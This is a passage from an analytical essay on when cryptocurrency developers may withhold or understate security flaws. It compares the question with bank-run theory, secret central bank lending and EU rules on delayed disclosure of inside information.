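Telling the truth about a flaw helps only those attackers who could not have worked it out from the fix. Suppose, using invented rates, that an attacker has a 10% chance each day of working it out from the fix alone, and a 60% chance each day after reading that the flaw creates coins. After three days, the chances of having worked it out are 27% and 94%, so understating the flaw helps a great deal. After 30 days, the unaided attacker has a 96% chance, so the understatement gives almost no protection. AI tools that read fixes quickly would shorten the useful period. Partial disclosure can delay attackers by a few days, which is enough if most operators will upgrade in that time.

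Maxwell (2018) argued in *Bitcoin Core update notice* that instructions must be concise to be effective. He was explaining why the project told everyone to install the same version when repairs for older ones existed. His point supports a brief notice, but not a misleading one. Wuille's message was shorter than the release notes and did not misdescribe anything.

After the full disclosure, Bitcoin Optech advised anyone who had not upgraded, and anyone using a lightweight wallet that relies on miners to check the rules, to wait for about 30 new blocks, or about five hours, before trusting a payment. The wait gives the network time to detect and reject a forged coin. In the three days before the full disclosure, merchants had no reason to think they needed this precaution.

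Holders who would have sold are a harder case. If the developers had published everything on 17 September, the price would probably have dropped within minutes, and only the fastest sellers would have got the old price. Holders can't all sell to one another at that price, so the silence cost most of them less than it seems. The silence cost buyers more, because if news of the flaw lowers a coin's price by 10%, someone who spent $10,000 before the news loses $1,000, and whoever sold to them avoids that loss. But if an attacker strikes before the repair is in place, the holders who would have sold lose money because of a risk that others chose for them.

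People have a stronger complaint about not being told if they could have protected themselves without shifting losses to others. For example, a merchant could have waited five hours for a payment, or an exchange could have paused deposits. Developers can often recommend such steps without fully explaining why.

The promise that the truth will follow soon has a mixed record:

| Case | What developers held back | Time from repair to explanation | What ended the wait |
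|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2018 | That a miner could create coins | 3 days | A public post |
| Solana, 2025 | What the urgent repair was for | About two weeks | The developers' own announcement |
| Polygon, 2021 | The flaw and a theft | 24 days | The developers' own announcement |
| Ethereum, 2020 | That a release repaired a flaw | 114 days | A network split |

Szilágyi wrote that Geth's developers had fixed a number of similar flaws over the years and never published them. Bitcoin Core's developers have a written disclosure policy, but in April 2026 they released a major version without the advance notice of upcoming security disclosures that it required, as darosior (2026) acknowledged in *doc*, a proposed change to the release instructions.

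Developers can make the promise easier to check. Less than two hours after Corallo's discovery, Maxwell recorded a timestamped hash of a test that demonstrated the creation of coins. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that reveals nothing useful about its contents. This later let the developers prove that they had known the full severity that evening. A team could publish a hash of the complete notice alongside the partial one, with a date for releasing the rest. This would not force the team to meet the date, but everyone would know that something was missing and when to ask for it.

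Promising a later explanation would also bring the notice closer to silence than to a false statement. Users who read "install this urgently, we will explain on Friday" know that there is more to learn, but if the notice mentions only a crash, they reasonably assume that a crash is the worst that could happen, even though every word is accurate. Zcash's 2018 story about an accidentally deleted file went further, because it included a claim its authors knew was false.

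How much this matters depends on whether people can later check what the developers tell them. Bitcoin's users could check for themselves that nobody had forged coins in 2018. When exploitation leaves no trace, holders must rely mostly on the developers' account of how likely it is, and developers who have just admitted misleading them will find it harder to persuade them. If the developers also can't watch for attacks during the wait, they can't end it early when one begins. For both reasons, understating a flaw is much harder to justify for a shielded pool than for Bitcoin.

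### People who hear first

Developers usually first tell whoever can protect the network fastest. On 17 September 2018 Corallo phoned or messaged the heads of Slush Pool, a Bitcoin mining pool, and shared the fix with them 87 minutes before it became public. They confirmed 18 minutes later that they had upgraded. Solana's developers choose validators by the size of their deposits. In both cases large operators hear first. A secret can stay among a few people only if a few people control most of the network, so private coordination works best on the least decentralised networks.

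If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one does is about 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200.

After the 2020 split, Ethereum's developers considered keeping a list of companies to warn about critical flaws. CoinDesk reported that Micah Zoltu opposed it because it would favour some projects over others, and that Szilágyi thought every early disclosure created a weak point. An early warning would have given Infura an advantage over its competitors, and a leak could have harmed everyone. Two people who commented on Szilágyi's account suggested that quietly warning large providers such as Infura might have helped. Feist's proposal avoids choosing which companies to warn, since a later release marked critical reaches all of them at the same time.

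Anyone who hears about a flaw early can also trade on that knowledge. A validator who got a call on the evening of 17 April 2025 knew 27 hours before the public that Solana had an urgent security problem, and could have bet on a fall in the price of Solana's token without knowing what the problem was. The accounts that Bitcoin Core, Polygon and the Solana Foundation published mention no agreement not to trade, and contain no evidence that anyone traded on early knowledge. Securities law may forbid some trades of this kind, but it was not written with volunteer developers and anonymous validators in mind.

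The existing safeguards are mostly informal. Slush Pool learned only about the crash, so it had less to trade on than the developers who knew about the forged coins. Bitcoin Core released its repair to everyone within hours, which left little time to profit. Rewards such as Polygon's give a finder a reason to report a flaw instead of using it to steal, though the finder could collect the reward and still bet against the coin.

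Knowing about a flaw early can also be a burden. Fields explained that if he had put his name on his report about Bitcoin Cash, and a stranger had exploited the flaw the next day, the report would have been proof that he had the means to do it, and he would have had no way to show that he was innocent. Anyone told early is in a similar position, which gives them a reason to behave well and perhaps a reason to decline early notice.

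Within three days of the first report, Bitcoin Core's developers published a record of who had known what, and at what minute. A record like that shows whom to ask about suspicious trades, but it can't reveal the trades themselves because exchanges keep customers' accounts private.

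## When leaving is panic and when it is prudence

Fear of panic is a common reason for keeping a flaw secret. The four people who hid Zcash's 2018 flaw expected an announcement to cause panic, and Antoine Poinsot gave the same reason for opposing vague warnings about Bitcoin Core. But someone who sells a coin because a stranger may have forged a tenth of the supply is not panicking. Keeping the flaw secret from that person may help other holders or the developers without helping them.

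In 2009 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, described a panic as a general run by short-term lenders on a group of financial institutions, as quoted in an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. His description does not explain why each lender leaves. Some holders sell because the asset may be worth less, while others join a run because they expect everyone else to sell. Leaving is prudent if the holder would still leave knowing for certain that everyone else would stay. A panic is a wave of departures by people who would have stayed if they had that assurance.

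A panic in this sense can happen without fear or confusion, with everyone in it reasoning correctly about what the others will do.

### How a sound bank can fail

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and lend the money for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed why customers value this arrangement and why it leaves even a sound bank open to a run. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond) later explained the model with numerical examples. The bank below works the same way, with invented numbers.

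A hundred people each deposit $100, and the bank lends out the whole $10,000. Each $100 lent brings back $150 after two years, but only $100 if the bank calls in the loan after one. After a year, 20 depositors turn out to need their money, while the other 80 can wait. The bank can't tell who is who, so it promises $110 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides whatever is left at the end of the second year among those who waited.

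If only the 20 withdraw, the bank calls in $2,200 of loans to pay them. The remaining $7,800 grows to $11,700, so each patient depositor gets $146.25. The 20 get $110 each, compared with the $100 they would have got back by lending the money themselves.

Suppose the patient depositors come to believe that everyone will withdraw. The bank would owe $11,000 but could raise only $10,000. The first 90 people in the queue would get their $110, the next would get the last $100, and nine would get nothing. A patient depositor who believes this should join the queue, and if enough of them do, the belief comes true even if nobody doubts the loans. Together, the depositors then collect $10,000 instead of the $13,900 they would have collected without the run.

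Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no single depositor could do better by acting differently. With these numbers, leaving pays more than waiting once 73 of the 100 withdraw. Diamond and Dybvig showed that government deposit insurance can remove the bad outcome. Patient depositors who know they will be paid have no reason to queue, and if they don't queue, the guarantee may cost nothing.

### How bad news starts a run

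In that model any rumour can start a run, and the theory can't predict how likely a run is. Real depositors usually run after bad news. The table shows what happens to the same bank if depositors learn that its loans will return less than they expected.

| Each $100 lent will return | Each patient depositor gets, if only 20 withdraw | Leaving beats waiting once | All depositors together get, if only 20 withdraw |
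|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $146.25 | 73 withdraw | $13,900 |
| $120 | $117.00 | 46 withdraw | $11,560 |
| $110 | $107.25 | anyone withdraws | $10,780 |
| $90 | $87.75 | anyone withdraws | $9,220 |

If everyone leaves, they get $10,000 in every row. At $120, a patient depositor who leaves is joining a run. At $90, leaving is prudent, and closing the bank early saves depositors $780 in total. The $110 row is awkward. The bank has promised too much, so each person is right to leave, although depositors would collect more in total if everyone stayed.

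*Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) changed the model so that the condition of the bank decides whether a run happens. Each depositor gets slightly different information about the loans. Someone who thinks the loans will return $114 would stay if the others stayed, but knows that some have seen slightly worse figures and will leave whatever the others do, which is a reason to leave too. People with slightly better figures can foresee this and reason the same way, and so on up to a depositor for whom staying and leaving are equally good. Below that cutoff everybody runs, and above it nobody does.

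The invented bank's cutoff is a return of about $156 on $100 of loans, if depositors care only about their average payout and their information is almost exact. The depositor at the cutoff treats every total number of people leaving, from 20 to 100, as equally likely. Averaged over those totals, leaving pays about $109 and waiting pays about 70% of the loans' return, so the two are equal at about $156. If the loans return between $113 and $156, depositors run from a bank that would have paid them more than $110 for waiting. This includes the original bank, whose loans return $150. If the bank had promised $105 for early withdrawal instead of $110, the cutoff would drop to about $129. Goldstein and Pauzner use this link between the promised payment and the cutoff to work out how generous a bank should be.

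Announcing a flaw can cause a run even when the news is only slightly bad. A bank keeps all its patient depositors when its loans look worth $157 and loses them all when the loans look worth $155. The size of a run is therefore a poor measure of how bad the news was.

Schliephake and Shapiro sort earlier research on bank runs by the cause it proposes. Some studies trace runs to signs that a bank may be insolvent, some to depositors' difficulty coordinating, and some, including Goldstein and Pauzner's, to both. Varadarajan Chari and Ravi Jagannathan added another possibility in 1988. Depositors who see a long queue can't tell whether the people in it know something bad about the bank or just need cash, so the queue alone may lead them to think less of the bank and leave.

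The bank runs of March 2023 fit the mixed account best. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records of payments between banks to identify 22 American banks that suffered a run, only two of which failed. The 22 tended to be weak, but many equally weak banks had no run, which suggests that expectations about other depositors also mattered. Large institutional depositors drove the runs, while small depositors mostly stayed put.

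### When silence helps

Economists have three well-known arguments for keeping bad news quiet. All three give serious weight to holders' interests, and each depends on conditions that banks sometimes meet.

Jack Hirshleifer published the oldest of these arguments in 1971. Suppose ten people each own $100 of a different coin, and they know that a flaw has made one of the coins worthless, but not which one. They could sign an agreement to share the loss, leaving each with $90. If someone names the bad coin before they sign, nine of them have no reason to sign and the tenth loses everything. For each person, the announcement replaces a certain loss of $10 with a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, while the total they own stays the same.

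The argument works only if somebody would have offered the insurance, and coin holders seldom have any. It also assumes that nobody can use the news to reduce the loss, but an exchange that hears of a flaw can stop accepting deposits. Finally, it applies only to insurance that people have not yet agreed on. Bad news doesn't destroy deposit insurance, because that is already in force.

In *Banks as Secret Keepers* (2017), Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton, Bengt Holmström and Guillermo Ordoñez argue that banks exist partly to hide information. A shopkeeper accepts a bank payment at face value without asking how the bank's loans are performing. If everyone could follow the loans daily, deposits would rise and fall in value like shares and work poorly as money. So banks keep what they know about their borrowers to themselves, and prefer to hold assets that outsiders have little reason to investigate.

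This argument depends on a claim having a fixed value and something to absorb small losses, such as shareholders' money. Coins like Bitcoin and Zcash have neither. Their prices move every minute, so silence about a flaw doesn't preserve a stable value. Outsiders can also investigate easily because the code is public. The argument applies better to a stablecoin, whose issuer promises to buy each coin back for a dollar, although holders may care a good deal about what backs that promise.

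Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), ask how much a regulator should reveal after examining banks. Suppose that 100 banks each need to raise $100 by selling an asset. The asset is worth $130 at 50 banks and $60 at the other 50, and only the regulator knows which banks are which. If the regulator says nothing, buyers offer the average, $95, and all 100 banks fall short. If the regulator reveals everything, the 50 strong banks raise the money. If the regulator instead gives a pass to the 50 strong banks and 37 of the weak ones, the average asset in that group is worth slightly more than $100, so 87 banks can raise what they need.

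Buyers who know how the regulator awards passes are not cheated, because they pay what the average asset is worth. But the regulator has to set the rule before seeing the results and then stick to it. Strong banks also have to accept $100 for an asset worth $130. If they know their own strength, they may hold out for more, which makes the best rule more complicated. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, silence can also be the worst choice in bad times, when buyers who hear nothing assume the worst.

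| Argument | What silence preserves | What it depends on | A coin with no insurer or lender of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirshleifer | The chance to agree on insurance | Willing insurers, and news that nobody could act on | Usually fails on both |
| Dang and colleagues | Deposits that people accept at face value | A fixed claim, a cushion against losses, and facts that are costly to learn | Fails on all three, though stablecoins come closer |
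| Goldstein and Leitner | Weak banks' ability to raise money alongside strong ones | Strong banks to share with, and a rule fixed in advance | Has no one to share with, but developers can fix a rule in advance |

A central bank can also lend to a sound bank during the run that secrecy was meant to prevent, so the bank only has to stay silent until the loan arrives. A coin's developers have no such lender. Silence can give them time to finish a repair, but if someone may already have exploited the flaw without leaving a trace, waiting doesn't make the news any better.

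### What a fall of 31% could mean

Suppose a coin trades at $100 when its developers announce a flaw, and suppose everyone agrees that there is a 5% chance that the coin is worthless. If it is otherwise worth what it was, the fair price is now:

(1 − 0.05) × $100 = $95

Revaluation explains a fall of 5%, but Zcash fell 31% in a day after the frank announcement of June 2026. Several things could explain the difference.

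Traders may have put the chance of forgery higher. If the coin is either worth its old price or nothing, a 31% fall means a 31% chance of nothing. But forgery needn't make a coin worthless. If a forger had increased the supply by a tenth, each coin would be worth about 9% less. By the same arithmetic, traders would have to be certain that the supply had grown by about 45% for forgery alone to explain the whole fall.

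Traders may also have feared other flaws. If there is a 5% chance that this flaw ruined the coin and a separate 27% chance that another one will, the fair price is about $69. Someone could hold this view while believing that nobody ever used the first flaw. Traders may also have wanted a discount for holding something they no longer felt able to judge. All of these are revaluations, and a trader with any of these reasons would sell even if everyone else held on.

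Some people sell because they are forced to, not because they have panicked or changed their minds about what a coin is worth. A trader might buy $100 of coins with $25 of their own money and $75 of borrowed money. If the price drops, the lender will sell the coins to recover the loan well before the fall reaches 25%. This selling pushes the price down further, which may force the sale of other borrowers' coins.

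What remains is the run. A run on a coin differs from a run on a bank, because nobody has promised holders a fixed sum and they can't all get out: every coin sold has a buyer. But people value a coin partly because others hold and accept it, and those who sell first get a better price. Suppose that each 1% fall frightens or forces enough people into selling to cause a further fall of k%. An initial revaluation of x% then grows to:

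x + kx + k²x + … = x / (1 − k)

| Initial revaluation | k needed for a total fall of 31% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.35 |

For a 5% revaluation to become a 31% fall, each percentage point of decline has to cause another 0.84 of a point. This is possible in a market with a lot of borrowed money, but a larger revaluation with milder feedback seems more plausible. The price alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

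Later prices give some help in telling panic from prudence. Prices that fell because people had to sell, or expected others to, should recover once the selling stops, while a revaluation should last until new facts arrive. Three days after its low, Zcash had regained nearly two fifths of what it had lost. That suggests the price had fallen somewhat too far, but developers had also proposed the Ironwood upgrade in the meantime, which was good news in itself. Records of forced sales, which some exchanges publish, would be better evidence, as would a survey asking sellers how likely they thought forgery was.

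### Do people run after cyberattacks?

So far no cyberattack has set off a major bank run. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) found modest but persistent outflows of deposits at smaller American banks after an attack. This looks more like customers changing banks than like a run, which would be sudden and might reverse. The IMF's economists used a commercial database of cyber incidents, and the annex on their data, *Cyber Risk* (2024), shows that they recorded whether a firm had suffered an incident in a given quarter or year. Such data would miss a run that began and ended within a few weeks, and any attack that a bank kept secret.

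*Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) considered a much worse attack. It examined whether 12 of the most important American financial institutions could pay if their large professional lenders withdrew money in a relatively extreme run. It found that they held enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals, even before borrowing from the Federal Reserve. Duffie and Younger were less confident that payments would go through, because companies that could not tell how far an attack had spread might refuse to send money through their usual banks. They suggested a standby payment bank that authorities could switch on in an emergency.

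*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines that second danger using records of real payments between banks. It models an attack that leaves one large bank able to receive payments but not send them, so money gets stuck there and other banks run short. When the victim was one of the five most active banks, the effects reached 38% of the network on average. The losses grew much larger when the other banks reacted by holding on to their cash, with missed payments of more than two and a half times the country's daily economic output.

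A bank that holds back cash because it expects others to do so is joining a run, even if no ordinary customer has noticed anything wrong. It may also be acting prudently if it can't tell whether the payments it receives are genuine. More information would help in that case, because banks that don't know which partner is affected hold back from all of them.

The attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 look at first like an example of a run. On 1 October, Shinhan Bank reported that intruders had exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. Two other large banks, KB Kookmin and Hana, reported smaller breaches the next day. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion at the country's five largest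 banks between 30 September and 11 October, a drop of 3%, or about $15 billion. By 14 October, the attacks had reached 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). Regulators had found no evidence that the intruders had obtained account or card numbers.

The starting date probably explains most of the fall. Many companies deposit cash at the end of a quarter and withdraw it days later. On 18 September, before any bank had reported a breach, the same five banks held 647.2 trillion won in such accounts, according to the news report *5대 은행, 입출식예금 51조 줄때 정기예금 60조↑…예대마진 방어 부담* (임, 2026). If the two reports counted the same kinds of account, the banks held more in them after the attacks than two weeks before the attacks.

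Deposits moved the same way in earlier months without an attack. Demand deposits across all Korean banks fell by 39.3 trillion won in October 2025, as companies withdrew their quarter-end cash and paid taxes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bank of Korea Releases “Financial Market Trends in October 2025”* (2025). Balances in a closely related type of account fell by 27 trillion won in July 2026, the largest monthly fall since records began in 2003. The central bank attributed that fall to taxes and to money moving into fixed-term accounts, according to 홍's *7월 통화량 12.7조↑⋯'역머니무브' 수시입출식예금 역대 최대 감소* (2026).

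Fixed-term deposits at the five banks also fell by 2.7 trillion won during those 11 days, a drop that quarter-end cash does not easily explain. But they were growing strongly again later that month as savers brought money back from the stock market, according to 송 (2026), in *집값 상승·‘빚투’에 10월 가계대출 2.6조 늘어… 은행 예금 11조 ↑*. Total bank deposits rose in October as a whole, according to central bank figures reported by 문 (2026), in *10월 은행 가계대출 5조원 증가···기타대출 3개월 만에 늘어*. They had fallen by 22.9 trillion won in October 2025, when there was no wave of attacks.

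The five banks' total deposits would not change if customers moved money from Shinhan to Woori, a large bank that was not on the regulators' list, so customers may still have pulled money out of the breached banks. Comparing each bank's daily deposits with the same days after earlier quarter-ends would show whether they did. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about how customers would react to an untraceable flaw, because Shinhan's customers learned that someone had copied their data, not that their money might have been forged or stolen, and most small savers had deposit insurance.

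### What disaster research can and can't add

Sociologists who study fires, floods and bombings have found mass panic rare. Enrico Quarantelli, in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), concluded that people flee blindly only under particular conditions, above all when they think the way out is closing and nobody will help them. People who believe they have plenty of time tend to leave in good order. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 bombings on the London transport system, who described strangers helping one another far more often than people pushing past. When officials issue warnings, the more common problem is that people wait to see whether neighbours and friends take the danger seriously before they act.

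This is a good reason to doubt officials who predict panic whenever the public hears bad news, but it is weaker evidence about runs. When a building has enough exits, one person's escape doesn't stop anyone else's, and people get out faster if they stay calm. But if a bank can pay only the first 90 of 100 customers, those who stay calm and wait lose their money.

An experiment that the psychologist Alexander Mintz published in 1951 comes closer to a bank run. Mintz gave each member of a group a string tied to a cone inside a bottle whose neck let only one cone pass at a time. When the group tried to get all the cones out, they took turns and managed it easily. When each person could win a small prize or pay a small fine depending on how their own cone fared, jams were common, even though nobody was in danger. Mintz concluded that the reward structure, not fear, produced the jams. Diamond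 and Dybvig later made much the same point about depositors.

Withdrawing money by phone removes some of the things that keep crowds orderly. The holder acts alone and never sees the people further back in the queue. Leaving takes seconds, so even a slight worry can prompt it. People still wait for confirmation, but it now arrives almost at once, as a falling price or a stream of messages from people who have already left. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, argue that the standard models explain why banks are at risk of runs but not how beliefs spread among depositors in real time. They simulated a bank that can process only so many withdrawals at once, using language models as depositors. Such a simulation can show which conditions make a run spread faster, but not how often real people would start one.

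Small American depositors had banking apps in March 2023, but most kept their money where it was, probably because it was insured. Coin holders have the same apps but no insurance, so we can't assume they would stay too.

### Whom silence protects

Suppose again that a coin trades at $100 and a flaw has left a 5% chance that it is worthless. The developers have already fixed the flaw, so announcing it can no longer help an attacker, and they are considering silence only to prevent a panic. They expect the price to drop to $69 if they disclose it.

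The first $5 of the drop reflects a risk that holders have borne since someone could first have used the flaw, so the announcement didn't cause that loss. Keeping the flaw secret only hides the risk from them. As with Bitcoin's partial disclosure in 2018, people who buy before the news overpay, in this case by $5.

The other $26 is the overshoot, if the estimate of 5% is right. A holder who sells at $69 loses that $26 to the buyer. Holders who don't sell lose nothing lasting if the price recovers. Silence would therefore protect people who would have sold in a hurry, at the expense of people who buy without knowing about the flaw. It isn't obvious that developers should prefer one group to the other, particularly when they hold the coin themselves.

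Some of the harm is a real loss, not a transfer. Lenders may fail, and miners may leave if their rewards no longer cover their electricity costs, which makes the network cheaper to attack. In the invented bank, a run destroys $3,900 that patient depositors would otherwise have collected. These losses are the part of the harm that secrecy can prevent. They are large for a bank with sound long-term loans and usually smaller for a coin, because selling a coin changes who owns it but not how many coins exist.

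The length of the silence also matters, as does whether holders knew it might happen. Suppose flaws like this one turn up once every two years and news of each lowers the price by 10%. If the developers always wait four days after learning of a flaw, someone who buys on a random day has about a 0.5% chance of buying during a silence and loses about five cents per $100 on average. If they wait 341 days, as in Zcash's first case, the chance is about 47% and the average loss is $4.67. Buyers who know the rule can easily allow for a loss of five cents. A published limit on silence helps holders in roughly the same way as the regulator's rule in Goldstein and Leitner's model, because people can accept secrecy in advance if they can estimate the expected loss.

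Silence is hardest to defend when the loss would fall on those who stay. If a shielded pool contains forged coins, those would mostly be the owners who trusted a reassuring notice. Unlike a bank, a pool doesn't need its owners to stay. A depositor who leaves a sound bank early forces it to call in good loans, but an owner who leaves a sound pool early only reduces the privacy of those who remain.

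## What banks and authorities may keep quiet

Unlike a cryptocurrency's developers, a bank can stay silent while it waits for a central bank loan. The Bank of England kept its loans to HBOS and RBS secret for more than a year from 2008, but news of Northern Rock's rescue leaked in 2007, and Silicon Valley Bank announced its own losses in 2023.

### Northern Rock: the news leaked first

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, raised only about a quarter of its money from ordinary savers and borrowed most of the rest from professional investors. On 9 August 2007 those investors largely stopped lending. The bank told its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), on 13 August, and the Bank of England heard the next day. Over the following month possible buyers and their advisers also learned the secret, but no sale followed, and the Bank of England agreed to lend to Northern Rock.

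Officials planned to announce the loan on Monday 17 September, but moved the announcement to 7 am on Friday because rumours reached the markets on Thursday 13 September. The BBC reported the loan on Thursday evening. Friday's official statement described the bank as solvent and its loans as good, but savers had already heard that it needed emergency help. They queued outside branches on Friday, Saturday and Monday, and the bank's website could not handle the demand.

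The savers had reason to worry, because British deposit insurance then paid only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. Someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300, and someone with £100,000 could lose £68,300. Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor, later said that it was not rational to start a run but was rational to join one. The queues ended after the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed all the bank's existing deposits on Monday afternoon.

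In its 2008 report, *The run on the Rock*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised officials for failing to plan a guarantee before they announced the loan. They had a month's warning but still had to improvise the guarantee, the one measure that worked. King told the committee that he would have preferred to lend secretly, as the Bank had done in the 1990s, but that EU rules on market abuse prevented it. Charlie McCreevy, the European commissioner responsible for those rules, disputed this. Even if secret lending was legal, it would have been difficult because so many people already knew that Northern Rock was looking for help.

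### HBOS and RBS: a secret kept for a year

A year later the Bank of England did lend in secret, through emergency liquidity assistance, which is a central bank's loan to a solvent bank that is short of cash. HBOS, Britain's largest mortgage lender, began borrowing on 1 October 2008, and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) followed on 7 October. Together they owed £61.6 billion at the peak on 17 October. The Bank took more than £100 billion of the two banks' assets as security. RBS repaid its loans by 16 December and HBOS by 16 January 2009.

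The Bank, the Treasury, the FSA and senior people at the two banks knew about the loans. The public knew that both banks were in trouble, because on 13 October the government announced that it would put £37 billion into RBS, HBOS and Lloyds TSB, a healthier bank that was buying HBOS. Officials described that rescue truthfully but left out the loans, which were larger at the time. King revealed them on 24 November 2009, 419 days after the first loan and 312 days after the last repayment.

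Ian Plenderleith, a former Bank of England official who reviewed the operation in 2012, judged that the lending had achieved its purpose and recommended better preparation for future operations. But the secrecy meant that Lloyds TSB's shareholders voted for the purchase of HBOS on 19 November 2008 without knowing about its emergency loan, which had peaked at £25.4 billion six days earlier. Some of them sued. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the document sent to shareholders should have disclosed that the emergency facility existed, but dismissed the claim because the claimants had not shown that the omission caused their loss.

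The ruling shows that a secret that protects depositors can leave investors voting on incomplete facts, even if the central bank recovers all its money. It does not show that secrecy was wrong for the financial system.

### Silicon Valley Bank: the problem announced before the cure

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies in California. By the end of 2022, its long-term bonds had lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. The bank published the loss in its accounts, but few customers looked there. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit.

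After the markets closed on Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion after tax, and that it planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. It presented these as steps to strengthen its finances. Its executives, their bankers at Goldman Sachs and a few prospective investors had known beforehand. On Thursday some venture capital firms told the companies they had invested in to withdraw their money, and the chief executive, Greg Becker, asked customers to stay calm. Customers withdrew $42 billion that day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning. On Sunday the government guaranteed all its deposits.

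Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led its review, blamed the bank's managers above all, and supervisors for acting too slowly. He also wrote in his April 2023 report that social media and a close-knit group of depositors had made the run unusually fast. The bank had not prepared to borrow quickly from the Federal Reserve, and was still trying to arrange the collateral on Thursday night.

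Silence might not have saved the bank, because its losses were real and a credit rating agency was preparing to downgrade it. But the bank told customers about the gap before it had the money to fill it, with two working days left before the weekend. If it had signed up the investors first, or announced the sale on Friday evening, officials would have had more time to arrange a loan or a guarantee.

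| | Northern Rock, 2007 | HBOS and RBS, 2008 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came out | A central bank loan | Central bank loans of up to £61.6 billion | A loss of $1.8 billion and a plan to raise money |
| How the public heard | A leak, hours before the notice | The governor told Parliament after repayment | The bank's own announcement |
| Guarantee of all deposits | After three days of queues | None announced for these loans | Two days after the bank closed |
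| Main criticism afterwards | Officials had not prepared a guarantee | Lloyds shareholders voted without knowing | Poor management and slow supervision |

### A secret loan and a secret flaw

Some lessons carry over to security flaws. Announcing a remedy together with the problem is safer than promising one, and a team needs a notice ready days before the planned announcement in case the secret leaks. Bitcoin Core's developers learned the need for early preparation in 2018, when others worked out how severe the coin-creating flaw was before the planned disclosure date.

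The comparison between secret loans to banks and secret flaws fails because a loan itself relieves the bank's shortage of cash, while a flaw stays open until someone fixes it.

The other difference concerns losses that have already happened. Suppose a bank owns £10 billion of sound mortgages, owes depositors £9 billion and has no spare cash. Depositors ask for £2 billion, and the central bank lends the bank that amount. The bank now owes £7 billion to depositors and £2 billion to the central bank, and can repay both as its mortgages pay off. If a thief has instead used a flaw to take £2 billion of the assets, the bank has £8 billion left and still owes £9 billion. A loan would let the earliest depositors withdraw their money in full, but someone would eventually lose £1 billion.

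Central banks are supposed to lend only to solvent banks, so they need to know whether a bank is solvent. Theft from a bank usually shows up when accounts don't match, but a central bank wouldn't have that evidence if a flaw could be exploited without leaving a trace. News of the loan to HBOS was harmless once HBOS had repaid it, but doubt about whether anyone had exploited the flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool remained after the flaw was fixed.

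### When European law allows a delay

European law now settles the question that King raised in 2007. The Market Abuse Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), requires companies with publicly traded shares or bonds to publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to move their price significantly. Article 17(5) lets a bank postpone publication to protect the financial system, for example when the bank is temporarily short of cash.

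The bank may delay publication only if publishing would threaten stability, the delay serves the public interest, the information stays confidential, and the regulator consents. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, explains that the threat must be to both the bank and the wider system, so a small bank will rarely qualify. ESMA (2018) expects the bank to estimate how long the delay will last and which events would end it. If the regulator refuses, the bank must publish immediately. ESMA's *Delayed disclosure of inside information under Article 17(5) of MAR* (2018) rules out relying instead on Article 17(4), which lets any company delay to protect its own legitimate interests.

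A flaw can be inside information even if nobody has exploited it, because the test is its effect on the price. But Article 17(5) is easier to apply to an unrepaired flaw than to uncertainty about whether a repaired one was exploited. If the flaw is still unrepaired, a bank could name its repair as the event that ends the delay in disclosure. If the flaw has been repaired and nobody can find out whether thieves used it, no later event is certain to settle the question, and the regulator would have little basis for agreeing to an end date.

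For most flaws, the ordinary delay under Article 17(4) looks more suitable, since a company has an interest in finishing a repair before attackers hear of the flaw. It is less clear how far that interest extends to a bank's stability, which Sciarrone Alibrandi and Malvagna examine. Degiorgio notes in *Publication of draft delegated act in terms of the Listing Act* that the EU's Listing Act also changed the conditions for delay. Since June 2026, the withheld information must not contradict the company's latest public statements on the subject. A bank that has just praised the security of its payment app may therefore find it harder to stay silent about a flaw in it.

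Either kind of delay ends if the secret gets out. A sufficiently accurate rumour obliges the company to publish, perhaps before it has finished the repair. It would have to explain how the flaw affects its business, but not where the flaw is.

Crypto-assets come under a separate EU law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation. It also requires issuers to publish inside information and lets them delay doing so, but has no equivalent of Article 17(5). It is hard to say who would have to publish for a coin such as Bitcoin, which has no identifiable issuer.

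### Which flaws start the clock

Several other laws set strict deadlines for reporting cyber incidents. They differ in who must report and how fast, but a flaw alone, without an incident, does not trigger any of the deadlines.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU | Financial firms tell their supervisor | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | An event that compromises systems and harms data or services |
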